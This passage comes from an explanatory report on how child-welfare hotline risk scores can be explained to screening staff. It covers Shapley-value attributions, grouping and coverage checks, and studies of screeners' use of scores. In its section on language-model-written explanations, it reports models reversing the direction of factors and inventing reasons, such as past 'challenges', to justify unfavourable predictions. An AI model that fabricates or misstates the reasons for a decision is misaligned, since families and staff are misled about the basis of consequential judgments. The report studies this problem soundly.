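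If a report names several children, the contributions shown must be those for the child whose score is on the screen, because an infant and a teenage brother could have quite different lists.

### Shapley values for other models

A random forest has no single weight for each factor, and the effect of one factor can depend on the others. The usual solution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute more in some combinations than in others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to predictions under the name SHAP. The contribution of factor i is

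φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ (phi) is the contribution of factor i.
- n is the number of factors in the model.
- S is a set of factors that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The sum Σ covers every possible S, including the empty set.
- v(S) is the model's average prediction when it has this case's values for the factors in S and values from reference records for the rest.
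- v(S ∪ {i}) is the same with factor i added, so the second bracket is the change that i makes.
- The exclamation mark means factorial, as in 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The method gives the model the factors one at a time, records how much the prediction changes when factor i is added, and averages that change over every possible order of adding the factors.

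When risk is measured as a probability, the amount each factor adds depends on the order in which the factors are counted. The two largest items in the invented case, referrals and placement, show this. With both at their averages, the risk is 4.7 percent. Using the case's actual value for referrals alone raises it to 10.9 percent, for placement alone to 10.0 percent, and for both to 21.4 percent. Referrals add 6.2 points if counted first and 11.4 if counted second, an average of 8.8. Placement adds 5.2 points if counted first and 10.5 if counted second, an average of 7.9. The two averages add up to the whole rise of 16.7 points.

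Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing credit for a prediction among the factors has all three of these properties: the contributions and the reference add up to the prediction, an absent factor gets no credit, and if the model changes so that a factor matters at least as much as before in every combination of factors, its contribution doesn't fall.

The drawback is that each factor in a 126-factor model would need 2¹²⁵ sets, about 4 followed by 37 zeros. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, estimates the answer from a sample of sets, and TreeSHAP takes advantage of the structure of decision trees. A weighted sum needs neither method. In log-odds, a factor makes the same difference whatever order it is added in, so the formula reduces to weight × (value − average). The 2017 paper could mislead a programmer here, because it gives the starting value for linear models as the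 model's constant, but the sum only works if the starting value is the prediction at average inputs.

### Adding related factors together

The "infant" line in the table combines two factors. Age in years has a weight of +0.05, and the average child is six, so a child aged zero gets 0.05 × (0 − 6) = −0.3. Being under one has a weight of 1.0, and 10 percent of referred children are under one, so an infant gets 1.0 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.9. Without grouping, the screen would list the child's age as protective and age band as a serious risk. Both numbers are correct, but only their total, +0.6, describes how age affected the score.

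The Larimer team combined factors this way, by adding up their contributions. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, had to solve the same problem with American census records, where 12 facts about each person became 106 model columns, so occupation alone would have received 15 separate contributions. Some explanation software also varies such columns independently, so it runs the model on records with two occupations or none.

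For models other than weighted sums, an agency can instead treat each group as one player in Shapley's formula. *groupShapley* (2021) calculates that sorting 50 factors into five groups reduces the computation by a factor of more than ten trillion. A group's contribution can differ from the sum of its factors' separate contributions when factors in different groups affect each other.

Each factor should belong to exactly one group, or the lines won't add up to the score. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) adds a residual group for factors outside the named ones. Grouping can also hide large contributions that cancel out. If referrals from the past year contribute +1.5 and older ones −1.4, a line for "referral history" shows +0.1 and drops to the bottom of the list. Developers can look for such groups and let staff expand them to see the individual factors.

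### Small factors that add up

In the invented case, the factors not shown on the screen added up to −0.2, which hardly matters. Suppose instead that 395 hidden factors contributed +0.005 each. Each would be too small to list, but together they would add almost 2.0, nearly as much as the +2.2 from the five listed lines. The risk would be 76 percent, but a screener who added up the visible reasons would get 31 percent and have no way to find what made up the difference.

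LASSO reduces this problem by setting some weights to zero, but doesn't remove it. If a screen listed five of the 126 factors in Allegheny's version 2, the other 121, at the same size, would together add 0.6, as much as being an infant adds in the invented case.

A useful check is the share of the total that the displayed factors cover:

coverage = sizes of the displayed contributions ÷ sizes of all contributions

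The size of a contribution is its value without the plus or minus sign. The displayed lines have sizes of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 2.8. The 395 small factors that aren't displayed add another 1.975, so coverage is 2.8 ÷ 4.775, or 59 percent. We ignore signs because a remainder of −0.2 looks harmless but could consist of +3.0 and −3.2.

The screen should always include the line for all remaining factors. An agency can also set a minimum coverage and, when a list falls below it, warn staff plainly that no short list explains the score.

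### Overlapping factors trade credit

Allegheny uses overlapping counts of a child's referrals over 90, 365 and 548 days. One version of a model might put all the weight on the 365-day count, while another spreads it evenly over the three. Their predictions could be almost identical, but "referrals in the past year" would contribute +0.9 in the first and +0.3 in the second. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with the same predictions can still have different SHAP reasons.

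Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of correlated factors cannot be faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete (putting every factor in order) all at once. If factors A and B are interchangeable, some good models rely more on A and others more on B. A stable ranking has to give the same order for all of these models, so it is wrong about some of them. It can avoid this by calling the two factors a tie, but then it is no longer complete.

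In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had unstable rankings of the factors' overall importance across all cases. When credit moves between two factors, it will also change the list for a single family. LASSO is an extreme case because it can keep one of two near-duplicate factors and drop the other, so the one it keeps gets all the credit.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brought the rate of reversals below 1 percent. That suits a researcher who wants to know which facts matter in general, but it suits a hotline less well because the averaged reasons would partly describe models that did not produce the score. Adding the overlapping factors together is simpler, and in the referral example it gives a combined line of +0.9 under either model.

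To check the groups, developers can retrain the model on several random samples of the records and explain the scores of the same hundred or so families each time. Retraining on identical data would be a weak test because LASSO would produce nearly the same model each time. If a line in the explanation changes a lot between versions while the scores barely change, it probably belongs in a group with another line that changes in the opposite direction.

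### The reference group changes the reasons

The average referred child is a common reference, but others are also sensible. A supervisor who wants to know why this infant scored higher than other infants needs a comparison with infants. In the invented case, that comparison would remove the contribution of age, which had been a main reason for the score, even though neither the family nor the model had changed. If the other averages stayed the same, the reference would rise from −3.0 to −2.4, which corresponds to 8.3 percent, and the infant's result would still be 26.9 percent.

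Some software uses zero for every factor as its reference. In this model, that would describe an impossible child, one aged zero but not under one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of representing absent factors, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. When the reference was zero, the odds that reviewers called an explanation clear were 43 percent lower than average. The clearest version drew each absent factor separately from the range of values in the data, and its odds were 52 percent higher than average.

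The designer must also choose how the calculation handles correlated factors. The marginal version replaces an absent factor with values from the reference records, whatever the rest of the case looks like. This may produce impossible families, but a factor that the model doesn't use always gets zero credit. The conditional version uses only values that fit the known facts. This produces more realistic families, but it can give credit to a factor that the model never uses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates this with a model that returns its first input. If the second input is correlated with the first, the conditional version gives the second some of the credit.

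The marginal version seems better for a hotline, because a conditional explanation could list a parent's criminal case as a reason for a Douglas County score even though the model there doesn't use criminal cases.

Agencies can check how much the comparison group matters by explaining the same sample of scores relative to all referred children, then to children in the same age group, then to last year's referrals. If the top reasons change often, the screen needs to show which group was used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every published attribution should state such choices, since every method involves them.

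### Reruns and rival methods

Explanation methods that rely on sampling can give different reasons for the same score. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, trained neural networks on medical records with 278 factors and ran KernelSHAP five times for each of 84 patients, keeping the model and prediction the same. The top three factors differed in 78 to 84 percent of comparisons between two runs, and the top factor differed in 34 to 38 percent.

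Part of that instability came from a setting that limited each explanation to ten factors. But explanations also varied between reruns in a credit dataset with only ten factors. The top three factors changed in 49 percent of comparisons when the software used 100 reference records, and in 19 percent when it used 1,600. A popular shortcut replaces the reference records with a few typical ones. This made the explanations more consistent, but they often differed from those based on the full set.

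The reasons given for a confident prediction can still vary from run to run. One German loan applicant had a 94 percent predicted chance of being a bad risk, but no factor ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. A stability report for that applicant could show that savings, checking account, credit amount and credit history each made the top three in three runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting ranges like these instead of a single list.

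Weighted sums avoid this problem because the software can calculate their contributions exactly. This is a good reason to use LASSO, since the tree-based methods added little accuracy in Allegheny. An agency that uses a sampling method should measure how much the results vary between reruns before it interprets any other change.

Patel tested whether age bands affect explanations. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that such choices can alter SHAP importance. Patel kept a trained model fixed and grouped ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands before the model received them. The size of SHAP's age contribution changed by more than the noise between reruns in all six tests. For LIME, another popular method, the change exceeded the noise in only two. The order of the factors hardly changed with either method. A ranked list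 of reasons may therefore stay much the same when the age bands change, even if the bars showing the size of each contribution change length.

LIME creates many slightly altered copies of a case, scores them with the model, and fits a simple weighted sum that gives the closest copies the most influence. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In Patel's settings they measure how steeply the prediction changes with each factor, while SHAP measures how far the case is from a reference, so the two methods can disagree without either having failed. For a hotline model that is already a weighted sum, LIME in this form would put the factors in much the same order for every family.

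Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical sign that a reason is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that it is correct. Agreement between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP is weaker evidence than agreement with LIME, because both estimate Shapley values. For a weighted sum, the exact formula should take priority over any agreement among methods.

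Developers can also test the listed reasons directly against the model. In a deletion check, they set the listed factors to their average values one by one, starting with the one that contributes most, and see how the prediction changes. In the invented case, the risk falls from 26.9 percent to 13.0 percent with the referrals set to average, to 6.3 percent with the placement also set to average, and to 3.6 percent once the infant's age is added. If deleting the top reasons barely changed the score, the list would be wrong or badly incomplete.

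A small-change check alters a case slightly and compares the change in the reasons with the change in the prediction. For example, if the infant turns one overnight, the age contribution falls from +0.6 to −0.35 and the risk drops from 26.9 to 12.5 percent. Both are a fall of 0.95 in log-odds, so the explanation is accurate, but the developers should reconsider a model in which a first birthday changes the score this much. If the reasons had changed that much and the score had not changed, the explanation method would be at fault.

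These checks test whether an explanation matches the model, not whether people can use it. In a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the zero reference did best on the deletion check, but reviewers found its explanations the most confusing. Across all eight versions, good results on technical measures did not predict clarity or confidence.

### Contributions are not causes

Benefit history contributes +0.2 in the invented case because the model learned that families with such records more often had a child removed. That pattern could reflect poverty, closer contact with officials or something else that the records don't contain, so the contribution doesn't show that ending the family's benefits would make the child safer. Sarpong and Commey point out that contributions describe causes only under assumptions that people rarely state and that real data meet even more rarely.

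Screeners are interested in causes. Those in Larimer asked for explanations of what could change to reduce a child's risk, but the model could not provide them.

An agency can't tell from the model's output whether a factor is a cause. That takes outside evidence, such as a trial of a service. But the agency can check whether its wording implies a cause. For each factor, staff can ask whether the child would be safer if someone changed only that fact. If the answer is no or unknown, the text should describe past records, as in "children with this history were removed more often". The agency can then show screeners a few lists of reasons and ask what they would do about each one. If anyone suggests stopping food aid, the wording still implies that food aid causes harm and should be revised.

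### How other explanations are computed

Contributions divide up a prediction that the model has already made. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would produce a different result. Suppose an agency flags every case above 15 percent. In the invented case, changing "earlier placement" from yes to no lowers the total by the full weight of 1.0 and brings the risk down to 11.9 percent. The contribution was only +0.8 because it measured the difference from the average child, not from a child without a placement. Three fewer referrals would lower the risk to 13.0 percent, also below the threshold. The family can't make either change, because both concern the past.

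Zytek and colleagues built a version of this that let screeners change up to four factors and see the new score. It also listed how the score would change if each true/false factor were switched individually. Overlapping factors cause problems here too. In the invented case, changing the infant's age to six raises the risk to 33.2 percent if the "under one" factor stays on, but lowers it to 15.4 percent if the software updates both. A what-if tool therefore needs rules that keep related factors consistent.

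A similar-case explanation searches past records for the closest matches. The Larimer prototype used a nearest-neighbour method, which measures the distance between two cases across all their factors, and gave every factor equal weight. If a list had as many benefit factors as Douglas County's, two families could match mainly because of their benefit records. The method also does not use the model's weights, so matched cases may have similar records but very different scores. Developers could reduce both problems by grouping the factors first and weighting each group by its influence on the score.

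A global explanation describes the model across all cases. For Larimer, Zytek and colleagues used permutation importance, which shuffles one factor's values among the cases and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Overlap between factors can make this measure misleading too. If developers shuffle the 365-day referral count but leave the 90-day and 548-day counts alone, the model can still get most of the information from those two, and referral history looks unimportant. Shuffling all three together gives a better estimate of its importance. Staff can learn little about one family's score from even a correct global ranking. Whether a child has had an earlier placement could be the most important factor in the whole model and still contribute only −0.2 to the score of a child who has never had one.

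## Choosing what to show staff at the moment of decision

An agency can produce factor contributions, what-if results, similar cases and global rankings for every score, but a team with ten minutes per family can't read them all. For the *Sibyl* study, Zytek and colleagues designed pages for each and asked Larimer County's screeners which ones helped. The screeners nearly always picked the list of factors behind the child's own score. But in studies in Allegheny County and at a European employment service, staff found important things missing from such lists or made worse decisions after reading them.

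### What the Larimer screeners found difficult

The researchers worked for about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors who regularly screened reports. In December 2019 they spent two days watching teams work without the model. The teams weighed protective factors, which could include a mother's efforts to keep an aggressive partner away from her children.

The researchers then added the score. In a practice session over video, three teams each decided seven to nine real past referrals and afterwards described how they had used the scores. All three teams had reservations, which the researchers grouped into four difficulties.

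The teams didn't trust the score, and they had no way to settle a disagreement with it. When it went against their intuition, they tended to disregard it, though sometimes they guessed at how the model worked and tried to justify the result. One high score did make a team look again at the family's history, which is presumably what the county wanted. The teams were also confused about what the score predicted, and one said they didn't know enough about what it meant to use it accurately. Their main ethical worry was that people would look only at the number and stop thinking critically.

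When the researchers asked what would help, the screeners were sure they wanted the reasons for each score. They disagreed about whether seeing similar past cases would help, and some thought these would take too long to take in.

### Five pages and a test

The researchers mocked up five pages, collected comments on them, and tested four. The percentages below are shares of case analyses in which people called a page helpful.

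| Page | What it showed | Screeners' comments on the design | Screeners | Non-screeners |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Case-Specific Details | Each factor's contribution to this child's score | The most interesting page | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor Distributions | Typical records of past children with a given score, and the share removed from home | Too much to read during a decision, but useful in training | 20.5% | 8.0% |
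| Sandbox | The new score after a user changes some factors | Users might take it as advice on what to change, but it could help supervisors | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Global Factor Importance | A ranking of factors across all cases | Intuitive, but better for training | 0% | 0% |
| Similar Cases | Timelines of past cases with similar records | Could lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies | Not tested | Not tested |

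Twelve data and social scientists tried the tool first so that the researchers could fix obvious problems. Thirteen screeners then completed 73 analyses. In each one, they read a real caller's account with the names changed, looked at the score and the pages, decided whether to screen the call in, and answered questions about what had helped.

This is good evidence that screeners want a list of contributions, but weaker evidence against the other pages. The list opened by default, and screeners used to deciding quickly may not have had time to look at the rest. The study also can't show whether the list improved decisions. A program had generated the factor values to resemble real records, so the researchers had no outcomes to check the decisions against and relied on what screeners said was helpful. One screener complained that the tool didn't match the caller's account, which the generated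 values may explain. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the study, also helped develop the model.

The screeners' comments on trust are a reason for caution. When they trusted a score at least moderately, they most often said it was because the score agreed with their own view. Five answers mentioned how many factors the page listed, such as "very few risk factors". Neither agreement with a screener's view nor the number of factors listed is good evidence that a score is right, and that number depends partly on where the designer cuts off the list.

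Experience also seemed to affect how much people relied on the score. The scientists said the score had affected their decision "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of analyses, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners. One scientist used the score to justify screening out a case without looking at all the factors. New hotline recruits might behave more like the scientists than the experienced screeners.

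### Ten factors, side by side

The test version listed more than 400 factors, many with a weight at or near zero. A screener asked to see only the "material" ones, so the final version shows the ten factors with the largest contributions and has a button for the rest. Staff can also search the full list or filter it by category.

The final version can show factors that raise the score beside those that lower it, as screeners did in their own discussions. This may also reduce the effect of reading order. Zytek and colleagues warn that listing protective factors first could lead to different decisions than listing risk factors first, because people give too much weight to recent or memorable information.

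The researchers used "risk factor" and "protective factor" rather than "positive contribution", because a higher risk score is bad news to a screener. These familiar terms don't suit every line. The parents' missing dates of birth that puzzled one screener appeared as a large blue bar, the colour for protective factors. A ten-line limit wouldn't necessarily remove a bar that large. "Raises the score" and "lowers the score" would be safer headings, because they describe the calculation without making a claim about the family.

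### What Allegheny's workers asked for

For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues discussed ten ideas with 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County. Most of the workers had years of experience with a tool that showed a score without reasons. The researchers had sketches for seven of the ideas but not for the other three, and not everyone had time to see every idea.

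Six of the seven workers who saw a sketch of factors they might have overlooked found it at least somewhat helpful. Another sketch showed the main factors behind the score next to things the model could not take into account, and six of eight workers found it helpful. A supervisor said the list would make it easier to justify disagreeing with a score. These responses support the Larimer result, but all seven workers who saw the first sketch said its value depended on the detail behind each factor. One pointed to the line "mother's fourth referral" and asked what was in the reports, since feuding neighbours sometimes report each other repeatedly. Links to the source records would let screeners check what the reports said.

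Another screener wanted to see only unusual factors. Staff in Allegheny have already read the family's records before they run the tool, so a list of the largest contributions may mostly repeat what they know. A ten-line list might be more useful if it put the least expected factors first, but neither study tested this.

The most popular idea let workers add or remove information before the tool calculated the score. All eight who saw it expected it to help. This seems at odds with the Sandbox's 16.4 percent in Larimer, but the Larimer page was for hypothetical questions, whereas Allegheny's workers wanted a score for the family as they knew it. They complained that procedure made them include relatives who played no part in the child's life, and even some who had died. The Allegheny workers were also responding to a sketch, which is easier to like than a working page is to use during a decision.

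Staff were divided over a curve showing the range of scores a case might have received. Two supervisors would have looked only at its peak, and one screener expected to be more confused by it. Workers preferred a notice that a case was unusual, with the reason. One remembered a child with serious mental health problems who had a low score, probably because another county had provided the child's services and Allegheny's data did not include them. A notice that records from other counties might be missing would have been more useful to that worker than a curve.

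The paper's title comes from a supervisor who objected to seeing the outcomes of similar cases: "I don't care if your neighbor's case is kind of like yours". Another worker feared that staff would assume similar cases always end the same way. Yet six of nine workers thought similar cases would be at least somewhat useful, partly because they could help different screeners make consistent decisions. The supervisor's objection still matters, because two families can have matching records while only one has a dangerous adult in the house.

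A list of reasons also can't fix a model that staff think predicts the wrong thing. All five workers whom Kawakami and colleagues asked about this agreed that the tool predicted a different kind of risk from the one they were judging. Two said they looked at a child's safety over the coming days or months, while the tool predicts removal over two years. *Sibyl* had ruled this problem out in Larimer because the developers had designed the model to provide relevant information, but that is better evidence of what the developers intended than of what the screeners needed.

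These were opinions about sketches from one county, so they show what workers wanted and why, but not what would have improved their decisions.

### When a listed reason contradicts what staff believe

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that tested a list of reasons at six job centres in a European Union country. Counsellors were given a model and had to judge whether each newly registered person would still be out of work a year later. In three centres, 77 counsellors saw a risk level and a probability. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six factors and their SHAP contributions. A high-risk prediction came with the six factors that raised the risk most, a low-risk prediction with the six that lowered it most, and a medium-risk prediction with three of each.

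The trouble arose when the lists mentioned college education. The model tended to give graduates a higher risk, while counsellors who saw no reasons often revised graduates' risk downwards. The researchers compared counsellors' final judgments with what later happened to 5,728 people whom the model had rated as high risk. Judgments in the centres with lists were correct about 3.5 percentage points less often than in the others when the list didn't mention college education, and about 14 points less often when it did. Most of the extra loss of accuracy came from cases in which the counsellor changed the model's assessment.

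Wan and colleagues think that a surprising factor draws attention away from other relevant facts. But they randomised six offices rather than the 156 individual counsellors, so other differences between the offices could account for part of the gap. They also inferred the counsellors' beliefs about graduates from their decisions instead of asking about them. Still, the experiment suggests that showing staff a true reason may do harm.

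The list should include factors that staff find surprising, because leaving them out would misrepresent the score. Staff may also be right to object to these factors, since they sometimes have information that the model lacks. Wan and colleagues suggest telling counsellors why the model might link a factor to higher risk. An agency could add a short note explaining this to each surprising factor.

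### Reasons written by a language model

Some workers would rather read an account than a list. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) reports interviews in an American county that uses a score from 1 to 10 to allocate housing. The interviewees were four county workers, five people from charities and 12 people who were or had been homeless. Managers kept the workers from learning how the model calculated the score. One worker described telling people that their score qualified them for nothing, and said that then "we're both helpless". A charity worker wanted a written account of events, because a cannabis charge and a domestic violence charge mean very different things even if both appear in the data as jail.

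Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can turn a list of inputs' contributions to a score into fluent paragraphs, but this is not the narrative the charity worker asked for. If the list includes only "jail in the past year", the model has no information about the charge.

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, used GPT-4o to write such paragraphs. Their software sends the model the name, value and contribution of each of the most important factors, a line about what the prediction means, and a few sample texts in the style users want. If a house's 2,090 square feet of living space has a contribution of 16,382.07, GPT-4o might write that the living space adds about $16,400 to the predicted price. Writing and grading a text cost less than half a cent.

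GPT-4o also did most of the grading, by comparing each text with the original contributions. Without sample texts, the results scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but were long and didn't match the desired style. With five handwritten samples, they were much shorter, but accuracy fell to 3.1. The best combination was one handwritten sample and three that the software had generated and checked, which raised accuracy to 3.8.

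The grader made mistakes too. The developers adjusted its instructions until its grades matched people's on 48 of 50 test texts, but it still passed one of the 16 inaccurate ones. It also had trouble with phrases such as "the larger file size", probably because it didn't have the averages needed to check them. Such comparisons are essential at a hotline, where each contribution depends on how a child differs from the average. If a text gets a low grade, the system can show the ordinary chart instead. The developers did not test the texts on users.

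### Checking the text against the numbers

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a more detailed check. A language model reads the finished text and extracts each factor's rank, direction and value. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table, and the model that wrote the text gets a list of errors to correct. The best version reduced the number of texts with errors from 30 in 100 to 3. The same check guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so the 3 would not include texts whose errors it missed. Most of the checking mistakes that He and Martens found were errors reported in correct texts. Adding another language model to make the writing flow better made the order of factors less accurate on four of the five datasets.

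The most dangerous error is reversing the direction of an input's effect, because the text can still sound sensible. In an example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the text attributed a borrower's high risk partly to their age, income and plan to fund a business, but all three had lowered the risk. Of the text's four checkable claims, only the one about home ownership got the direction right.

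*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured how often language models misstate whether a factor counted for or against a person. Five models explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, using the three most important factors in each case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right for 98.6 percent of factors, GPT-4.1 for 94.4 percent, and the two smallest models for 71 and 76 percent. In 86 percent of the direction errors, the explanation presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

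These errors can fall unevenly on different groups. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range. As a result, the text correctly said whether the most important factor helped or hurt the employee for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. Hiding each person's sex from the language model would not solve this, because the errors came from how it described work experience.

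For a third of the students, the overall prediction was unfavourable even though all three listed factors pointed towards passing. Two of the language models then made up reasons for the bad result, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class. The same could happen with a hotline score that rests on hundreds of small contributions. If the few factors listed don't explain the score, a language model could invent a reason, perhaps about a parent.

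Even at the best of these rates, with 98.6 percent of factors given the right direction, about 13 percent of texts covering ten factors would get the direction of at least one factor wrong (1 − 0.986¹⁰), assuming that errors are independent. With Allegheny's 80 decisions a day, that would affect about ten families a day. A check like He and Martens's would catch many of these errors, and newer models may make fewer. But a county that wants to keep family records on its own computers might have to use a small model, and the small models did worst.

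Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that a good explanation should read as a connected story with causes and effects, and propose ways to measure this. In their sample text about a loan, the applicant's age "pulls the assessment back" towards good credit risk. This fairly describes how the model reached its result. In child protection, however, a story-like explanation may make readers more likely to mistake an input's contribution to the score for a cause of the risk.

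A safer option for a hotline is a template sentence that people write once and software fills in: "This child has had [4] earlier referrals, [more] than the average referred child, which [raises] the score." The software chooses "raises" or "lowers" directly from the input's contribution to the score. Screeners will read these sentences dozens of times a week, so a predictable form may help, although Cedro and Martens consider such templates rigid and unnatural.

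### Matching the explanation to the occasion

During a ten-minute decision, staff need to know what moved this child's score and what the score leaves out. A short list of contributions does most of that, and it is the only page that the Larimer screeners found helpful in most cases. The invented infant from the previous section, whose predicted risk was 26.9 percent, might appear like this:

| Raises the score | Lowers the score |
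|---|---|
| 4 earlier referrals (average: 1) █████████ | No perpetrator named ███ |
| Earlier foster placement ████████ | All remaining factors combined ██ |
| Child is under 1 ██████ | |
| Benefit records ██ | |

The screen would show "27% predicted chance of removal from home within two years" above the table and a line such as "Not included: what the caller reported today" below it, along with any warning about missing records. Each factor would link to the records behind it. The screen would leave out the what-if page and the global ranking, which would only take time away from the caller's report.

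A supervisor reviewing a disputed case has more time and a specific disagreement to resolve. The full list of factors and the what-if page are both useful here, and the what-if page can show whether one doubtful record accounts for a high score. Larimer's screeners suggested this use. One Allegheny screener also wanted to see how a family's score had changed from one referral to the next, which would help a supervisor tell a new danger from an old history. The list of factors can go into the file with the reasons for an override.

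Staff have time in training to study how the model behaves in general, because no family is waiting for a decision. On the Factor Distributions page, trainees can pick a score, such as 15, and see how many past children with that score were later removed from home. Trainers can use the global ranking to discuss surprising factors before staff see them in a real case. Some Allegheny workers also wanted feedback on their own past decisions, but others feared that managers would use it against them, so the agency should decide who can see this feedback before offering it.

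People auditing the model need details that a good screen for staff leaves out: the original factor names, every weight, the separate contributions within each group, and accuracy figures for different kinds of families. A screener should see "No siblings on record", but an auditor looking for a coding error needs to see the FALSE value behind it. Similar cases can also help auditors, and Larimer officials suggested using them to investigate odd predictions after the fact. If the agency uses a language model to write reasons, Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend auditing the texts separately from the scores. Their method generates each text with the person's sex, race or age included, withheld and swapped, then compares the results.

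## Teaching staff what the score includes and leaves out

A list of reasons beside a score is only useful to staff who know what the score predicts and which records the model uses. Staff who don't know this tend to make up their own theories. Eiermann and colleagues have transcripts of teams doing this in Douglas County soon after the county began using the tool, and screeners in Allegheny County were still doing it after about five years of daily use. Some of their theories were right, but staff also relied on the wrong ones, usually to explain why a score they disliked must be mistaken.

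### What Douglas County's teams did with the score

The county agreed to film its screening meetings for a randomised trial in which only some teams could see scores. It filmed 52 meetings, and research assistants transcribed the 41 recordings that survived. The transcripts record what people said while they were deciding, so they don't depend on anyone's memory.

In their three hours of training, caseworkers learned that the scores came from past child welfare reports and benefit records, left out the current report, and didn't require them to do anything. Usually one person in the room could explain what a score meant, but others knew less. One caseworker took a high score to mean "there's a lot of risk factors", and some admitted they hadn't read the training materials.

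Teams spent more than 10 of the average 12 minutes on the records, the new report and a first discussion before they opened the tool. They had already reached an answer by then, so the score served as a second opinion.

When the score matched the team's own view, staff moved on, saying that a low score "sounds about right" or that their work was done. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question the score in these cases.

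Scores in the middle annoyed people. One team that couldn't decide about a complicated family looked at the score, saw an 8 and reacted with "eh?". A caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means", and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage chance of removal within two years for each score. At the time, this was less than 5 percent for every score below 9, so the 8 was a prediction of low risk. Nobody discussed the percentages in the transcripts, perhaps because nobody had told staff what percentage should lead to an investigation. Zytek and colleagues attribute the confusion in Larimer County to the tool giving a number instead of suggesting a decision.

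Teams talked most about a score when it surprised them. They often made a game of guessing the score before seeing it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and was told the score was 15. She or he then asked about the family's history, heard that it was "not too bad", and stuck with 8. Teams usually explained such gaps by faulting the tool. They said it gave too much weight to the past or to a single fact, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context they had.

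Some of these criticisms were accurate. One child had been injured in a fight with their mother, and a caseworker pointed out that without the family's history the score "would be a 1", because the tool didn't use the description of the injury. Other criticisms were guesses, such as when a team thought a score was too high "probably because of the alcohol", although the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks. Nobody in the room knew whether or how much alcohol affected the score.

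The mistake about criminal records matters most for training because it suggests that staff can misunderstand what a score includes even after hearing an accurate list of inputs. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although trainers had told them which sources the scores came from and court records were not among them. A likely cause is that teams read court records and child welfare records in the same step of the meeting and called both "priors".

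Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing the score of 16, one caseworker returned to the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, and argued that the team couldn't rule out abuse. In the second, a team had screened out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another report open. After seeing the score of 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable", and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open report to propose a joint investigation. In both cases staff went back to the facts of the report because of the score, which is arguably the best use of it.

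The researchers also tested whether reports with higher scores were more likely to go to investigation. They found no association (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04 and p = 0.72). With so few reports, the margin of error is wide, and a score ten points higher could go with odds of investigation anywhere from about 60 percent lower to 80 percent higher. The test also measures influence only indirectly. If long family histories had affected both the scores and the teams' decisions, the two would have been associated even if nobody had looked at the scores. The two changed decisions are more direct evidence that scores rarely swayed anyone, though only some of the 207 reports went to teams that could see a score.

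The study covered one county in the early months of a new tool. The county has since updated the tool, and meetings moved online during the pandemic. Caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings, which might have made them more careful or more eager to show independence. But they chatted freely about their private lives, so they probably weren't guarding every word. The teams didn't find the tool very informative, but Eiermann and colleagues saw no sign that anyone resented it or felt threatened by it.

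### How Allegheny's screeners worked out their own theories

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited Allegheny County's hotline for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work. They sat in on 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

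The county published a lot for outsiders but deliberately told its own screeners little, because the designers and managers worried that staff would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Workers remembered some basic training, years earlier, in how to run the tool and view the score. Few could recall being told which factors it used, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked.

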